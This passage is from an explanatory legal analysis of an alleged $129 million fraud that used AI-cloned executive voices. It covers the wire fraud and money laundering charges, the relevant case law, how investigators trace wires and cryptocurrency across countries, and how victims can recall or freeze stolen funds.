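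The reports imply that the group converted the full $129 million, but the amount could easily be lower. A bank may have recalled part of a wire, the people who lent their accounts may have kept a share in ordinary money, and the cryptocurrency sellers would have charged fees.

Prosecutors have not said whether anyone later changed the cryptocurrency back into cash. The group would probably have had to sell some of it eventually, since few landlords or car dealers accept cryptocurrency. Each sale would have required another exchange or broker, giving investigators another chance to identify someone involved. If the group sold very little before the first arrest in June 2026, most of the proceeds may still have been in cryptocurrency.

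## The laundering charges and what prosecutors must prove

Prosecutors could charge money laundering without publishing which coin the group bought, who sold it or which wallets received it, but they would need much of that evidence at trial. A jury can convict only if it unanimously finds every element of a charge proved beyond reasonable doubt, and it must decide each charge separately for each defendant.

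### Seven counts and 104 years

*Three Charged in $129 Million AI CEO Impersonation Scheme* (Smith, 2026) describes a seven-count indictment. Bot Mutiny lists the counts, which are the same for Soall, Hazan and Sheetrit.

| Charge | Counts | Maximum per count | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to commit wire fraud | 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| Wire fraud | 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| Aggravated identity theft | 2 | 2 years | 4 years |
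| Money laundering conspiracy | 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| Money laundering | 2 | 20 years | 40 years |
| **All counts** | **7** | | **104 years** |

*Wire fraud* means using electronic communications across state or national borders in a scheme to obtain money by deception. *Aggravated identity theft* means using a real person's identity without permission while committing certain serious crimes, including wire fraud.

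Greig reports that each man faces up to 104 years in prison, the sum of the maximum sentences for all counts. ABC News gives 20 years, the maximum for a single count. The three laundering counts account for 60 of the 104 years, more than the other charges combined.

The total is a poor predictor of anyone's sentence, because a judge usually decides whether prison terms run one after another or at the same time, and few defendants get the maximum on every count. Spain or the United Kingdom could also agree to extradition on only some of the counts. American prosecutors then generally could not try the defendant on the rest.

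The identity theft counts work differently because each carries a fixed two-year sentence rather than a maximum. In announcing an insurance fraud case, the U.S. Department of Justice described this sentence as mandatory and consecutive, meaning that it is added to any other prison term. The judge may let two identity theft terms overlap with each other.

The same prosecutors' office took another launderer, Victor Ahaiwe, to trial, and he got far less than the maximum. According to the U.S. Secret Service's *Secret Service investigation uncovers multi-million dollar money laundering operation* (2022), his group laundered money from romance frauds and from business email compromise, in which criminals use false or hacked emails to make organisations pay them. A jury convicted him of bank fraud conspiracy, money laundering conspiracy and aggravated identity theft. The judge sentenced him to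 seven years, two for the identity theft and five for the other charges. The defendants in the impersonation case could expect longer sentences if convicted, because federal sentencing guidelines weigh the amount of money lost heavily, but Ahaiwe's sentence is probably a better starting point for estimating theirs than the 104-year maximum.

Federal law allows up to 30 years for wire fraud that affects a financial institution. One of the alleged victims is a bank, so the 20-year figure suggests that prosecutors either based the wire fraud count on another company or chose not to seek the higher maximum.

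### Which laundering law applies

Bot Mutiny's list does not give section numbers, but the penalties make it fairly clear which law prosecutors used. The two main federal money laundering offences are section 1956, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and section 1957, which carries up to 10. A laundering conspiracy has the same maximum as the offence the members agreed to commit, so the 20-year figure for that charge also points to section 1956.

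Section 1957 would have been easier to prove in one respect, because it doesn't require any attempt to hide the money. It covers almost any transaction of more than $10,000 in criminal proceeds through a bank or similar business. However, it applies only to offences in the United States or to offences abroad by people with certain legal ties to the country, such as citizens and permanent residents, so it is a poor fit for three foreign nationals and accounts in eight foreign countries.

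Section 1956 contains several versions of the offence, including one for financial transactions with criminal proceeds and another for transfers of money into or out of the United States. Under either of these, prosecutors can try to prove that the purpose was to conceal something about the proceeds or to promote further crime. The published allegations fit the concealment purpose. The two laundering counts might cover one offence of each version or two separate transactions.

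Each laundering offence under section 1956 can also bring a fine of up to $500,000 or twice the value of the property involved, whichever is greater. If one offence involved converting all the money allegedly taken from the Rhode Island bank, the maximum fine would be about $5.4 million.

### Proceeds, knowledge and a transaction

To prove that a financial transaction was concealment money laundering, prosecutors must show that the money came from a crime listed in the statute, which includes wire fraud. They do not need a separate conviction for the fraud, but they must prove to the jury that it happened and that at least some of the money in the charged transaction came from it. If the jury did not believe that the fake CEO and lawyer tricked the company, the laundering charge would fail too.

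The group's costs do not reduce the proceeds. If the group paid helpers or bought software out of a victim's $5 million, the whole $5 million still counts. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Santos* (2008) that "proceeds" meant profits in at least some laundering cases, which would have allowed a defendant to argue that expenses should be deducted, but Congress amended the law in 2009 so that proceeds include gross receipts.

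The defendant must also have known that the money came from some kind of serious crime, though not which one. A launderer who believed that a payment came from drug sales, when it really came from a deceived hospital, would still meet this requirement because drug dealing is also a serious crime. Judges can also instruct jurors that a person who was aware of a high probability that the money was criminal, and deliberately avoided finding out, had the required knowledge.

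This favours prosecutors when defendants played different roles. To convict Hazan or Sheetrit of laundering, they would not have to show that either man had heard a cloned voice or knew which company had paid. For the fraud counts, they would also have to prove that the defendant knowingly joined a scheme to deceive.

The transaction requirement is the easiest to meet. Sending money from a bank account to an exchange is a financial transaction, and so is paying a broker. Later transfers of cryptocurrency may also count. In 2014, the federal judge in Manhattan hearing the case of Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road, rejected the defense argument that such transfers do not count because cryptocurrency isn't money. Prosecutors would still have to identify particular transactions for the two laundering counts, and a general statement that $129 million became cryptocurrency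 would not be enough.

### Hiding money while moving it

Intent to conceal is likely to be the most contested element. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the transaction was designed, at least in part, to hide the nature, location, source, ownership or control of the proceeds.

The Supreme Court explained what this means in *Cuellar v. United States* (2008). Police in Texas had stopped Humberto Cuellar as he drove towards Mexico and found about $81,000 in cash in a secret compartment under the floor of his car. The money was in plastic bags, and the compartment contained animal hair, which prosecutors said was meant to mask the money's smell. They treated all this as proof of intent to conceal.

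The justices unanimously overturned the conviction. Cuellar had hidden the money to get it to Mexico, but prosecutors needed to prove that the purpose of taking it there was to conceal something the statute lists, such as who owned it. Their evidence showed how he moved the cash but very little about why.

Cuellar also argued that laundering has to make criminal money look like legitimate wealth, but the Court rejected this. Prosecutors in the impersonation case therefore would not have to show that anyone created fake invoices or invented an innocent explanation for the cryptocurrency. Showing that a purpose of the transaction was to hide who controlled the cryptocurrency would be enough.

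The federal appeals court that covers New York applied the decision strictly in *United States v. Ness* (2009). The defendant had moved millions of dollars in drug money through his armoured-car business, and those involved had worked secretly and avoided a paper trail. The court overturned his laundering convictions because secrecy during delivery did not prove that the deliveries were meant to conceal the money's source or ownership. Trial judges in Manhattan must follow *Ness*.

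Much of the most striking evidence in the impersonation case would help to prove fraud but is weaker evidence of laundering. The false lawyer's demand for secrecy, the nondisclosure agreements and the cloned voices hid the theft from the victim company while it was happening, but they do not explain why someone later exchanged the money for cryptocurrency.

### Would buying cryptocurrency be enough?

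Prosecutors can argue that the purchases make little sense except as concealment. The group already controlled the bank accounts holding the money and could spend it or send it on from there. Converting it took effort and incurred fees, and once the coins were in a private wallet, no bank had a record of who held them. The purchases would be harder to explain as investments if they came soon after each wire and followed the same pattern for different victims.

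Prosecutors in Chicago have made a similar argument against someone who allegedly sold the conversion as a service. Bloomberg Law's *Chicago Cash-to-Crypto CEO Accused of Money Laundering Scheme* (2025) reports the indictment of Firas Isa and his company, Virtual Assets LLC, which ran a cash-to-cryptocurrency exchange. They allegedly received at least $10 million from wire fraud and drug crimes, converted it and transferred it to virtual wallets to disguise its source and ownership. The allegation covers the transfers as well as the conversion, and it is the prosecutors' view rather than a court ruling that conversion proves intent.

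The defence could reasonably answer that the group may have bought cryptocurrency for convenience. It would have been a quick way to divide several million dollars among people in different countries, and it would have put the money beyond the reach of a bank trying to recall the wire. A thief could have either motive without wanting to hide where the money came from. The defence could add that most blockchains are public, and that a buyer who used an exchange under their own name left a better record than cash would have.

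Older cases about spending support this. In *United States v. Sanders* (1991), a federal appeals court in Denver overturned laundering convictions based on the purchase of two cars with drug money, because the buyers had done little to disguise who was paying or who would own them. The court warned against treating all spending of criminal money as laundering. An open purchase of bitcoin in the buyer's own name looks quite similar.

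After *Cuellar* and *Ness*, buying cryptocurrency probably should not be enough on its own to prove laundering. But the defence's explanation does not rule out laundering, because concealment needs to be only part of the purpose. If a group wanted cryptocurrency both to pay its members and to hide who they were, that would be laundering.

Jurors would also usually see other evidence alongside the purchase. Intent to conceal would be much more likely if evidence showed that the group used an account in a stranger's name, split a purchase among several buyers for no business reason, or sent coins through wallets that served no other function. A message asking for untraceable money would be even stronger evidence. The public descriptions of the case include none of these details, so it is hard to say how strong the evidence of intent is.

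### Conduct outside the United States

Section 1956 applies to conduct abroad only if the transactions involve more than $10,000 and, when the defendant is not a US citizen, at least part of the conduct occurs in the United States. The smallest published loss is more than $2.6 million, so the amount is not an obstacle. The location requirement could be an obstacle, because the U.S. Department of Justice calls all three defendants foreign nationals and the reports do not describe any of them as a US citizen.

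How much trouble this causes would depend on where each victim's money went. If a Florida company wired money to an American account and someone used that account to buy cryptocurrency, part of the conversion took place in the United States. If the money went to Slovakia and someone bought the cryptocurrency from a seller there, the conversion may have happened entirely abroad. The defence could then argue that the wire from Florida was part of the fraud and was complete before the laundering began.

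Prosecutors could respond by charging the wire from Florida itself as a transfer out of the United States. The appeals court in New York allowed something similar in *United States v. Piervinanzi* (1994), a case about a plot to steal from banks by wiring their money overseas. It upheld convictions for cross-border transfers intended to promote the fraud, an offence that doesn't require the money to be criminal proceeds already. It overturned a conviction under section 1957 because the money was not yet criminal proceeds. A promotion charge would also avoid the argument about intent to conceal. The published allegations emphasise concealment but don't rule out such a charge.

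The British financial technology company's loss of $11.6 million, the largest of the published losses, could be the hardest to bring under American law. A payment in dollars from Britain to the Emirates would probably have passed through a correspondent bank in New York. In *United States v. Prevezon Holdings* (2017), a federal judge in Manhattan accepted that foreign parties' use of such banks could count as conduct in the United States. A payment in pounds or euros might not have passed through an American bank at all. The prosecutors give the loss in dollars, but they may have converted it from another currency.

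Prosecutors must also show that New York is a proper place for the trial, but none of the six companies they describe is there. The failed attempt on the New York investment firm may help, because prosecutors can bring a laundering conspiracy charge in any district where a member acted to further the conspiracy, even if the act produced no money. For crimes committed outside every American district, federal law also allows a trial in the district where authorities first bring the defendant.

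### Conspiracy and the three roles

To prove the laundering conspiracy, prosecutors must show that two or more people agreed to launder money and that the defendant knowingly joined the agreement. In *Whitfield v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone took a concrete step to carry out the plan.

This makes the conspiracy count easier to prove than the other two laundering counts. A jury could convict on it even if investigators never traced any victim's money to a wallet. It would still need evidence that the members had agreed to launder the money, not just to steal and share it. The failed New York attempt could also help prosecutors show this. The group must have had an account ready to receive the $2.85 million, and proof that someone had also arranged to convert the money would be evidence of a plan made in advance.

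Conspiracy law also helps explain why Soall faces the laundering counts even though he allegedly spent most of his time posing as the lawyer. Under a rule from *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), a member of a conspiracy can be guilty of crimes that other members commit to further it, if those crimes were reasonably foreseeable. Soall could therefore be guilty of laundering even if he never handled the cryptocurrency himself.

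Soall's knowledge of the fraud would be easy to prove if the "Lawyer Call" script is authentic and he used it. According to *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*, the script had a prepared answer for an employee who asked whether anyone else had signed a nondisclosure agreement. But the published parts of the script cover the deception and do not show what he knew about where the money went afterward. If he received his share in cryptocurrency, as the Associated Press report on ABC News suggests, he would have had trouble claiming that he knew nothing about the conversion.

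Greig describes Hazan as in charge of the laundering, while The Jerusalem Post describes him as responsible for much of it. Sheetrit's role is less clear, since neither The Jerusalem Post nor Bot Mutiny connects him with a particular account, purchase or wallet. The Jerusalem Post says both men allegedly had other roles in the scheme as well.

Edelson reports that Sheetrit had shown off luxury cars and a $200,000 computer. This is weak evidence of laundering because the marketing business he ran could have paid for them, and he had talked publicly about his wealth, which would be odd if he wanted to hide the money.

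### Hazan's boasts

Hazan's alleged claims about his career could be among the most damaging evidence against him. A person who says he has laundered money since 1994 will struggle to persuade a jury that he thought a large payment from a stranger was innocent. Prosecutors can generally use a defendant's own words against him, even though the rules of evidence restrict second-hand statements.

The boasts are weaker evidence of the specific transactions in the indictment because they do not mention a victim, an account or a purchase of cryptocurrency. The claim to be "number one all over the world" sounds like sales talk. Hazan might tell a jury that he invented the whole story, but jurors could believe that he lied about the amount and still conclude that he was a launderer.

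It would help to know when he made the claims and to whom. A boast to an undercover agent in 2025 would be different from one to a friend years earlier. The published accounts do not give the date, so the "past three years" could overlap with the alleged scheme or fall entirely before it.

The $400 million works out to roughly $133 million a year if it covers three years, but only about $13 million a year if it covers the whole period since 1994, as Greig says. The three-year version is very likely correct, because Edelson attributes it to the indictment and Bot Mutiny attributes it to the press release.

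Federal rules would let prosecutors use Hazan's boasts about other crimes to prove knowledge or intent, but not simply to suggest that he is the sort of person who commits them. The judge could still exclude the boasts if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed their value as evidence. Hazan's lawyers could ask the judge to exclude the 1994 claim but allow the more recent one. To use the boasts against Soall and Sheetrit, prosecutors would probably have to show that Hazan was speaking to advance the conspiracy, for example by reassuring a partner, and not just bragging.

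### The 2008 conviction

The same rules would apply to Hazan's earlier conviction for conspiracy to commit bank fraud. Its age and the difference between the two crimes make it even less useful to prosecutors as proof of knowledge or intent.

If Hazan testified, prosecutors might also want to use the conviction to attack his honesty. Federal rules normally allow this for crimes of dishonesty. If more than ten years have passed since the conviction or release from prison, whichever is later, the judge may admit the conviction only if its value as evidence substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. That stricter test would apply unless Hazan stayed in prison until at least 2016.

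A judge could consider the conviction more freely at sentencing, but the guidelines leave many old sentences out of a defendant's criminal history. The alleged scheme began about sixteen years after the conviction. Under the usual limits, Hazan's old sentence would count only if it was longer than thirteen months and he either received it or was in prison for it during the fifteen years before the scheme.

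### What the defendants have said

Heaton (2026) writes in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* that Sheetrit's lawyers deny the charges. The article, which a British technology consultancy published on 27 November, includes no quotation or source for the denial. The claim may well be right, since the Associated Press had first contacted the lawyers three weeks earlier and they had had time to respond, but Heaton does not say whether they dispute the whole story or only Sheetrit's part in it.

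Bot Mutiny points out that the press release and the articles in The Record and the Guardian contain no defence response from Soall or Hazan. Defence lawyers often advise clients to say nothing in public this early in a case, particularly while they are fighting extradition, and silence is not evidence of guilt. The defendants would normally enter formal pleas only after reaching the court in New York.

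## Tracing the money

*Tracing* means following money from the victim's payment to whatever account, wallet or asset now holds its value. Prosecutors have clearly done some of this, since they give exact dollar amounts for six losses and name nine countries where the wires arrived. But the victims and their banks could have supplied all those details, so the details don't prove that investigators have seen any foreign bank's records.

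Prosecutors also allege that members of the group controlled the accounts. According to court documents cited in the Associated Press report on ABC News, the money was converted into cryptocurrency and then sent to the three defendants and others. A victim's payment records could not support either claim, so investigators presumably had other evidence, such as records from a receiving bank or an exchange, messages, or a witness's account. However, a grand jury needs only probable cause, a far lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, so evidence about a few of the payments may have been enough to support a general statement about all of them.

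Bot Mutiny and the other published summaries do not connect either of the two individual laundering counts with a victim, date, account or amount. Federal prosecutors often charge laundering in the words of the statute and identify the transactions later. The defence can ask the judge to order a *bill of particulars*, a document that provides such details before trial.

Tracing can mean finding out where the money went (*investigative tracing*) or showing that a particular asset represents a particular victim's money (*legal tracing*). Police could find a wallet holding money from a dozen companies and still not know how much of it belongs to each.

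### The victim's wire record

The victim's own records are the easiest to get, because a defrauded company usually wants to help. Its bank can supply the amount, the time, the receiving bank, the account number and the payee's name as the employee entered it. Since 2018, payments through Swift have carried a reference that stays the same from bank to bank, so the banks involved can usually check when the money reached the account.

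The victim's records end there. Even the payee's name may be useless, because many banks credit a wire by account number alone, so the fake lawyer could have given the employee any name that fit the story.

### The receiving bank's records

The receiving bank's file on the account is much more informative and should include identity documents, a phone number, the internet addresses used to log in, and every payment out of the account. Investigators need the outgoing payments to follow the money. The logins may be better evidence of who controlled the account, since someone running an account in a stranger's name still has to connect from somewhere.

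The file can also mislead them. The account holder may be a shell company, as in the alleged laundering network in New York and China that Law360 describes, or the paperwork behind a payment may be false. In a case against Russian nationals accused of hacking a cryptocurrency exchange, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the launderers entered into a fraudulent "Advertising Contract" in about April 2012. Such a contract would have given them a plausible answer if a bank asked about a payment made under it.

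International standards call for banks to keep transaction records for at least five years, so records of the first alleged frauds, in July 2024, should exist until at least mid-2029. Investigators are more likely to have trouble getting the records quickly than to find that a bank has destroyed them.

### Getting records from abroad

American prosecutors normally obtain foreign bank records through *mutual legal assistance*, the formal process by which one state asks another to provide evidence or freeze assets. Prosecutors in New York would write a request describing the crime and explaining why they need the records. A Justice Department office in Washington would send it to its counterpart abroad, which would check it against local law and pass it to a prosecutor or court. The bank's records would come back the same way, ideally with a certificate that lets an American court accept them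 without testimony from a bank employee.

A request to another country usually takes months to answer. In 2013 a White House review group estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to answer other countries' requests. The figure is old and doesn't cover the eight foreign countries in this case, but it gives a rough idea of the pace. If the money passed through several countries, investigators might need an answer from one before they knew where to send the next request. Three requests in a row at ten months each would take 30 months, longer than the roughly 28 months between the alleged start of the scheme and the announcement of the charges. Even a single request about a fraud near the end of the scheme might still have been unanswered when the charges were announced.

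The United States has mutual legal assistance agreements with the five EU countries and with China. Its agreement with the EU lets American investigators ask whether a named suspect has an account in a member state, which helps if they know the person but not the bank. A country can help without such an agreement, under its own law or a United Nations convention on organised crime.

Police forces and financial intelligence units can share information much faster than formal requests allow. NJTODAY.NEWS reports that Spanish and British police helped the FBI but does not specify what they provided. An officer in Madrid could, for example, tell an FBI agent within a day that money had left an account for a particular exchange. The agent could act on this immediately, but prosecutors would generally still need a formal request to show the bank's records to a jury.

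A Spanish judge with their own case could also issue a *European Investigation Order*, which requires another EU country to collect evidence. The receiving country normally has 30 days to decide whether to accept the order and another 90 to carry it out. Spain could then pass the records to New York if its agreements with the other countries allowed it.

Prosecutors can sometimes get bank records without going through a foreign government. American law allows them to demand records directly from a foreign bank that has a correspondent account in the United States, and since 2021 the demand can cover any account at that bank. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld contempt orders, with fines of $50,000 a day, against three Chinese banks that had refused to hand over records held abroad. The banks had argued that prosecutors should have used the treaty with China.

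Investigators can follow money through many countries if they have enough time. *La Guardia Civil destapa en Palencia una red internacional de estafas* (González, 2026) describes how the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces, investigated fake cryptocurrency investments. Officers followed more than 5,600 transfers through eight jurisdictions to the money's final destination. The sum was about €1.2 million, and the same money may have moved several times.

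The alleged impersonation scheme involved roughly ninety times as much money as the Spanish case, but probably far fewer payments from victims. That should make the money easier to trace through banks, unless the group split it into small amounts afterwards. Finding the money doesn't guarantee arrests, though. All six suspects in the Spanish case were still wanted on international arrest warrants when González reported on it.

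### From a bank payment to a wallet

In another invented example, the receiving bank's records include a $5 million payment to a cryptocurrency exchange. Large exchanges often give police the customer's name and wallet address on request, and an American exchange must comply with a grand jury's demand for records. In *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020), a federal appeals court in New Orleans held that investigators did not need a search warrant to get a customer's records from the exchange Coinbase.

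If the exchange won't cooperate, investigators can look for a withdrawal that matches the bank payment. Someone who spent $5 million on a stablecoin would receive slightly fewer than 5 million coins after fees. A single withdrawal of that size an hour later would be a good lead, especially if matching withdrawals also followed other victims' wires. But if the customer withdrew the coins in twenty uneven parts over two weeks, there might be dozens of possible matches.

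Bitcoin is harder to match because its dollar value keeps changing. Kunzelman (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, values the bitcoin stolen from one person in the Washington case at over $240 million, but prosecutors had put it at just over $230 million. With a difference that large, it could easily be hard to tell the right withdrawal from several wrong ones.

If investigators choose the wrong withdrawal at this point, they could trace every later transfer correctly and still learn nothing about the fraud, because the coins would belong to someone unconnected to it.

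### How reliable is blockchain analysis?

*Blockchain analysis* uses the public record of transfers to work out which addresses belong to the same person or business and where their coins went. Police often do this with commercial software from companies such as Chainalysis. Disputes are usually about who controlled the addresses, and rarely about whether a transfer took place.

In Bitcoin, one payment can combine coins from several addresses. The sender normally needs the secret key for each address, so analysts assume that all the addresses have a single owner. This assumption is usually right, but it fails when several people build a joint payment, which some do deliberately to confuse analysts.

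Another method follows the change from a payment. A person who spends part of a bitcoin holding often sends the rest back to themselves at a new address. An analyst who can tell which address received the change can keep following the same owner. An analyst who guesses wrong will mistake the recipient for the payer, and may then merge two unrelated groups of addresses. In a 2013 study of Bitcoin, Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues found that a simple version of the method put the exchange Mt. Gox and the drug market Silk Road in one enormous group, and they had to make the rule much stricter.

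Most stablecoins run on blockchains that work more like bank accounts, where an ordinary transfer has one sender and one recipient. Individual payments are easier to follow, but analysts can't use combined payments or change to group addresses. They rely on weaker clues, such as two addresses that always send coins to the same place.

The blockchain trail also breaks in places. When coins enter an exchange, investigators need the exchange's records to follow them further. Mixers deliberately break the trail, and they usually have no customer records to request. If investigators seize a mixer's computers, however, they may find records that help them match deposits with withdrawals. Services that swap a coin on one blockchain for a different coin on another also make tracing harder, although analysts can often match the two sides by amount and time.

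American courts have mostly accepted blockchain analysis. In 2022 a federal magistrate judge in Washington found it reliable enough to help establish probable cause for a search warrant. It faced a tougher test in the trial of Roman Sterlingov, who was accused of running a mixer called Bitcoin Fog. A Chainalysis witness said before the trial that she knew of no scientific studies measuring the accuracy of the company's software. The defence argued that the jury should not hear the results, but the judge allowed them in February 2024, and the jury convicted Sterlingov the following month.

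Prosecutors could point to many investigations in which other records had confirmed the software's findings. Those cases are good evidence that the method often works, but they are a poor measure of its error rate, because investigators tend to check a group of addresses when it leads to a suspect. If a mistaken group leads nowhere, they may never find out that it was wrong.

A judge in New York would not have to follow the Washington decisions but would probably also admit the analysis. The defence could still challenge individual conclusions before the jury. Prosecutors would have strong evidence if they used the software to find an exchange account and then proved who owned it with the exchange's own records. Their case would be much weaker if they relied only on a grouping of addresses to show that Hazan or Sheetrit controlled a wallet.

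### Whose money is in the wallet?

Legal tracing becomes difficult when several victims' money enters one account. In a hypothetical case, Company A wires $3 million and Company B wires $1 million to the same account before any money leaves it. The group converts $2.5 million into a stablecoin and spends the other $1.5 million on travel and parties. Investigators then find the wallet with all the coins still in it.

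The two companies lost $4 million between them, and only $2.5 million is left. Under *proportional sharing*, each company's share of the coins matches its share of the deposits. Company A supplied three-quarters of the money, so it can claim $1.875 million, and Company B can claim $625,000.

Under a *first-in, first-out* rule, the money that entered the account first also leaves it first. The result then depends on which wire arrived first and whether the group first converted money or spent it.

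| Rule and order of events | Company A can claim | Company B can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional sharing | $1.875 million (62.5% of its loss) | $0.625 million (62.5%) |
| First-in, first-out: A's wire arrives first, conversion comes before spending | $2.5 million (83%) | $0 |
| First-in, first-out: A's wire arrives first, spending comes before conversion | $1.5 million (50%) | $1 million (100%) |
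| First-in, first-out: B's wire arrives first, conversion comes before spending | $1.5 million (50%) | $1 million (100%) |
| First-in, first-out: B's wire arrives first, spending comes before conversion | $2.5 million (83%) | $0 |

For example, if Company A's $3 million wire arrives first and the group converts $2.5 million into coins before spending any, all the coins come from Company A's money. The group then spends Company A's remaining $500,000 and everything from Company B.

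First-in, first-out therefore gives Company B either all its money or none of it, regardless of how either company behaved. The rule comes from *Clayton's Case*, an 1816 English decision about payments in and out of a bank account. It is easy to apply, but it seems a bad way to divide a loss between two victims of the same fraud. English courts now often avoid it in such cases.

American courts usually prefer proportional sharing when they consider the victims to be in the same position. In *Cunningham v. Brown* (1924), the Supreme Court refused to use a tracing rule to favour some of Charles Ponzi's victims over others. In *SEC v. Credit Bancorp* (2002), the federal appeals court that covers New York approved a proportional distribution among defrauded customers whose assets had been mixed together.

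Under proportional sharing, timing can still affect how much each company recovers. If the group had spent the $1.5 million before Company B's wire arrived, it could not have spent any of Company B's money. A calculation that reflected this would give Company B its full $1 million and Company A the remaining $1.5 million. A court might use that calculation, or it might divide the coins by total losses because reconstructing every payment would cost too much.

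The choice between these rules would make no difference to the prosecutors in this example, because all $2.5 million came from fraud, whichever company it belonged to. The choice would matter if the account had also held legitimate money, or if a launderer had used the same wallet for several clients. If Hazan's alleged boasts are even partly true, victims of other crimes might have claims on the same coins.

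The same problem arises on the blockchain. Suppose a wallet holds 10 stolen coins and 90 legitimate ones, and its owner sends 50 to someone else. The recipient has 5 stolen coins under proportional sharing, but anywhere from 0 to 10 under first-in, first-out, depending on the order in which the coins arrived. Some analysts would treat all 50 as suspect. In 2018 Ross Anderson and colleagues at the University of Cambridge proposed tracing stolen bitcoin with the first-in, first-out rule from *Clayton's Case*, since the blockchain preserves the order of payments. An analyst who testifies that a wallet received a certain amount of stolen money should therefore say which rule produced the figure.

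### What the arrests could add

The arrests gave police a chance to look for evidence that bank records and blockchains don't contain. A phone might hold the keys to a wallet, a login for an exchange, or a message asking for payment to an address. With that address, investigators could identify the wallet without the exchange's records and work backwards to the purchase.

Investigators of the 2016 theft from the exchange Bitfinex had followed the stolen bitcoin for years when they decrypted a file in a suspect's online storage account in early 2022. The file listed about 2,000 addresses with their private keys, and almost all the addresses had links to the theft. It was much stronger evidence of who controlled the coins than any grouping of addresses could have been.

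A member of the group who cooperated could explain which broker sold the coins, who chose the accounts and how the others took their shares. But cooperating witnesses usually hope for a shorter sentence, so they have a reason to say what prosecutors want to hear. Their evidence would be far more convincing if it led investigators to a payment in a bank's records or on the blockchain.

The published accounts do not mention any seized phone or cooperating witness. Edelson repeats boasts that the indictment attributes to Hazan. Investigators may have learned of them from a message, a recording or someone who heard them, but the source is not public. If Spanish or British police took devices from the defendants, prosecutors in New York would probably need mutual legal assistance to get them, and they might still need the passwords.

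## Freezing and returning the money

No published report on the case mentions recovered money, a freeze, a seizure, a victim's lawsuit or an insurance claim. This is only weak evidence that the money is gone, because investigators often keep freezes secret while they look for more accounts, and few companies want to publicise that a fake CEO deceived them.

The reports do not mention a forfeiture allegation in the indictment either. *Forfeiture* is the court-ordered transfer to the government of property tied to a crime, or its value. The indictment very likely contains one, because a federal judge cannot order forfeiture at sentencing unless the indictment gave the defendant notice that prosecutors would seek it.

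### The payment that never left

The only payment known to have been stopped is the $2.85 million wire from the New York investment firm that Edelson describes. The firm's operations department halted it before the money left the firm's account, so the firm could keep the money without proving a crime, identifying a criminal or asking anyone's permission. Once a wire has left, the victim needs help from its own bank, the receiving bank and perhaps a foreign police force, and each has to decide whether to believe the victim. The account holder may object, and other victims may claim the same money.

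Banks are also understandably more careful because their mistakes can do more harm. A bank that wrongly blocks a customer's account may prevent an honest business from paying its staff, whereas the firm would probably have suffered only a delay and some embarrassment if its operations department had wrongly stopped a real deal.

### Asking the bank for the money back

A company that discovers the fraud after the wire has left can ask its bank for a *recall*. The bank sends a request to cancel the payment, and any correspondent banks pass it to the receiving bank. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) advises victims to request a recall immediately and to supply any *indemnification documents* the banks need. These are promises to cover the receiving bank's losses if it returns money that its customer was entitled to keep.

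At this stage, the company has to persuade the receiving bank to return the money, but it does not have to prove fraud in court. The bank generally has no duty to return money it has already credited, and it may want its customer's consent or an order from a local authority. It can return only what is still in the account.

A recall usually fails once the stolen money has been converted into cryptocurrency. The seller of the cryptocurrency then has the money and can normally keep it if they acted honestly, so the victim has to try to recover the cryptocurrency instead.

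The cover story probably made recalls less likely to succeed. An employee who believes in a confidential acquisition has no reason to worry when nobody mentions the payment for several days. The company may discover the fraud only when somebody asks the real CEO about the deal. It is not known how quickly any of the six published victims noticed.

### The FBI's rapid freezes

The FBI has a faster process called the *Financial Fraud Kill Chain*. A victim files a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), whose Recovery Asset Team asks the receiving bank to freeze the money. *Freezing* temporarily blocks the movement of money or cryptocurrency but does not determine who owns the funds. For wires to foreign countries, the team works with foreign police and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the American financial intelligence unit.

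The request is not a court order, so the team needs a credible complaint with full transaction details rather than proof. Older FBI guidance limited the international process to wires of at least $50,000 made within the previous 72 hours. The published losses are all far above $50,000, so the 72-hour limit would have been the harder condition to meet.

A request from the FBI can work when a private one has failed. In August 2025 a group buying a home wired more than $449,000 to a fraudster who had impersonated their lawyers by email. They told their bank, and their real lawyers contacted the receiving bank without success. After they filed a complaint, the FBI team asked for a freeze, and the receiving bank replied that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

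The FBI reports that the team started the process 3,900 times in 2025. The averages in the last row are calculated from the other two rows.

| | Within the United States | International | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3,574 | 326 | 3,900 |
| Money frozen | $507.0 million | $172.0 million | $679.0 million |
| Average frozen per incident | about $142,000 | about $528,000 | about $174,000 |

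Thieves had tried to take about $1.16 billion in these incidents, so the team calculates a success rate of 58%. This is the share of the money that banks froze, not the share of victims who got their money back. A few large freezes can raise the rate considerably, and some frozen money may never reach the victims. The report does not give separate rates for domestic and international wires.

The rate also leaves out every fraud for which the team did not start the process, including those that victims reported too late. Business email compromise alone caused $3 billion in losses in 2025, according to an FBI brochure. The $679 million is less than a quarter of that, and some of it came from other crimes, such as technical support scams.

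There is little reason to expect the New York case to match the 58% rate, which would mean about $75 million frozen. Eight of the nine countries are foreign, the victims may have been slow to notice, and the group allegedly converted the money. However, the 2025 figures show that large organisations can recover substantial sums if they act quickly. In 655 incidents in sectors including hospitals and financial companies, banks froze 56% of about $261 million.

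A freeze can also protect later victims. In March 2025, a false email about a property purchase tricked someone in Missouri into wiring over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI team had the account frozen. Its owner was another scam victim, whom fraudsters had told to send $1 million to Hong Kong, so the team also asked for help there. A month later, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the problem and contacted the Oregon bank, which recalled the wire.

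This protection works only if criminals reuse an account. The team can also try to freeze money at the next bank, which it calls a "second hop". In the New York case, the next bank might have been a cryptocurrency exchange's bank, and a quick request there could have stopped a purchase before the exchange released any coins.

### Freezes abroad

The FBI can't compel a foreign bank to freeze an account, so a lasting freeze must come from authorities in the country where the account is held. In many countries, police or the financial intelligence unit can briefly freeze money on suspicion. A prosecutor or judge must approve any extension, usually after seeing evidence linking the account to a crime.

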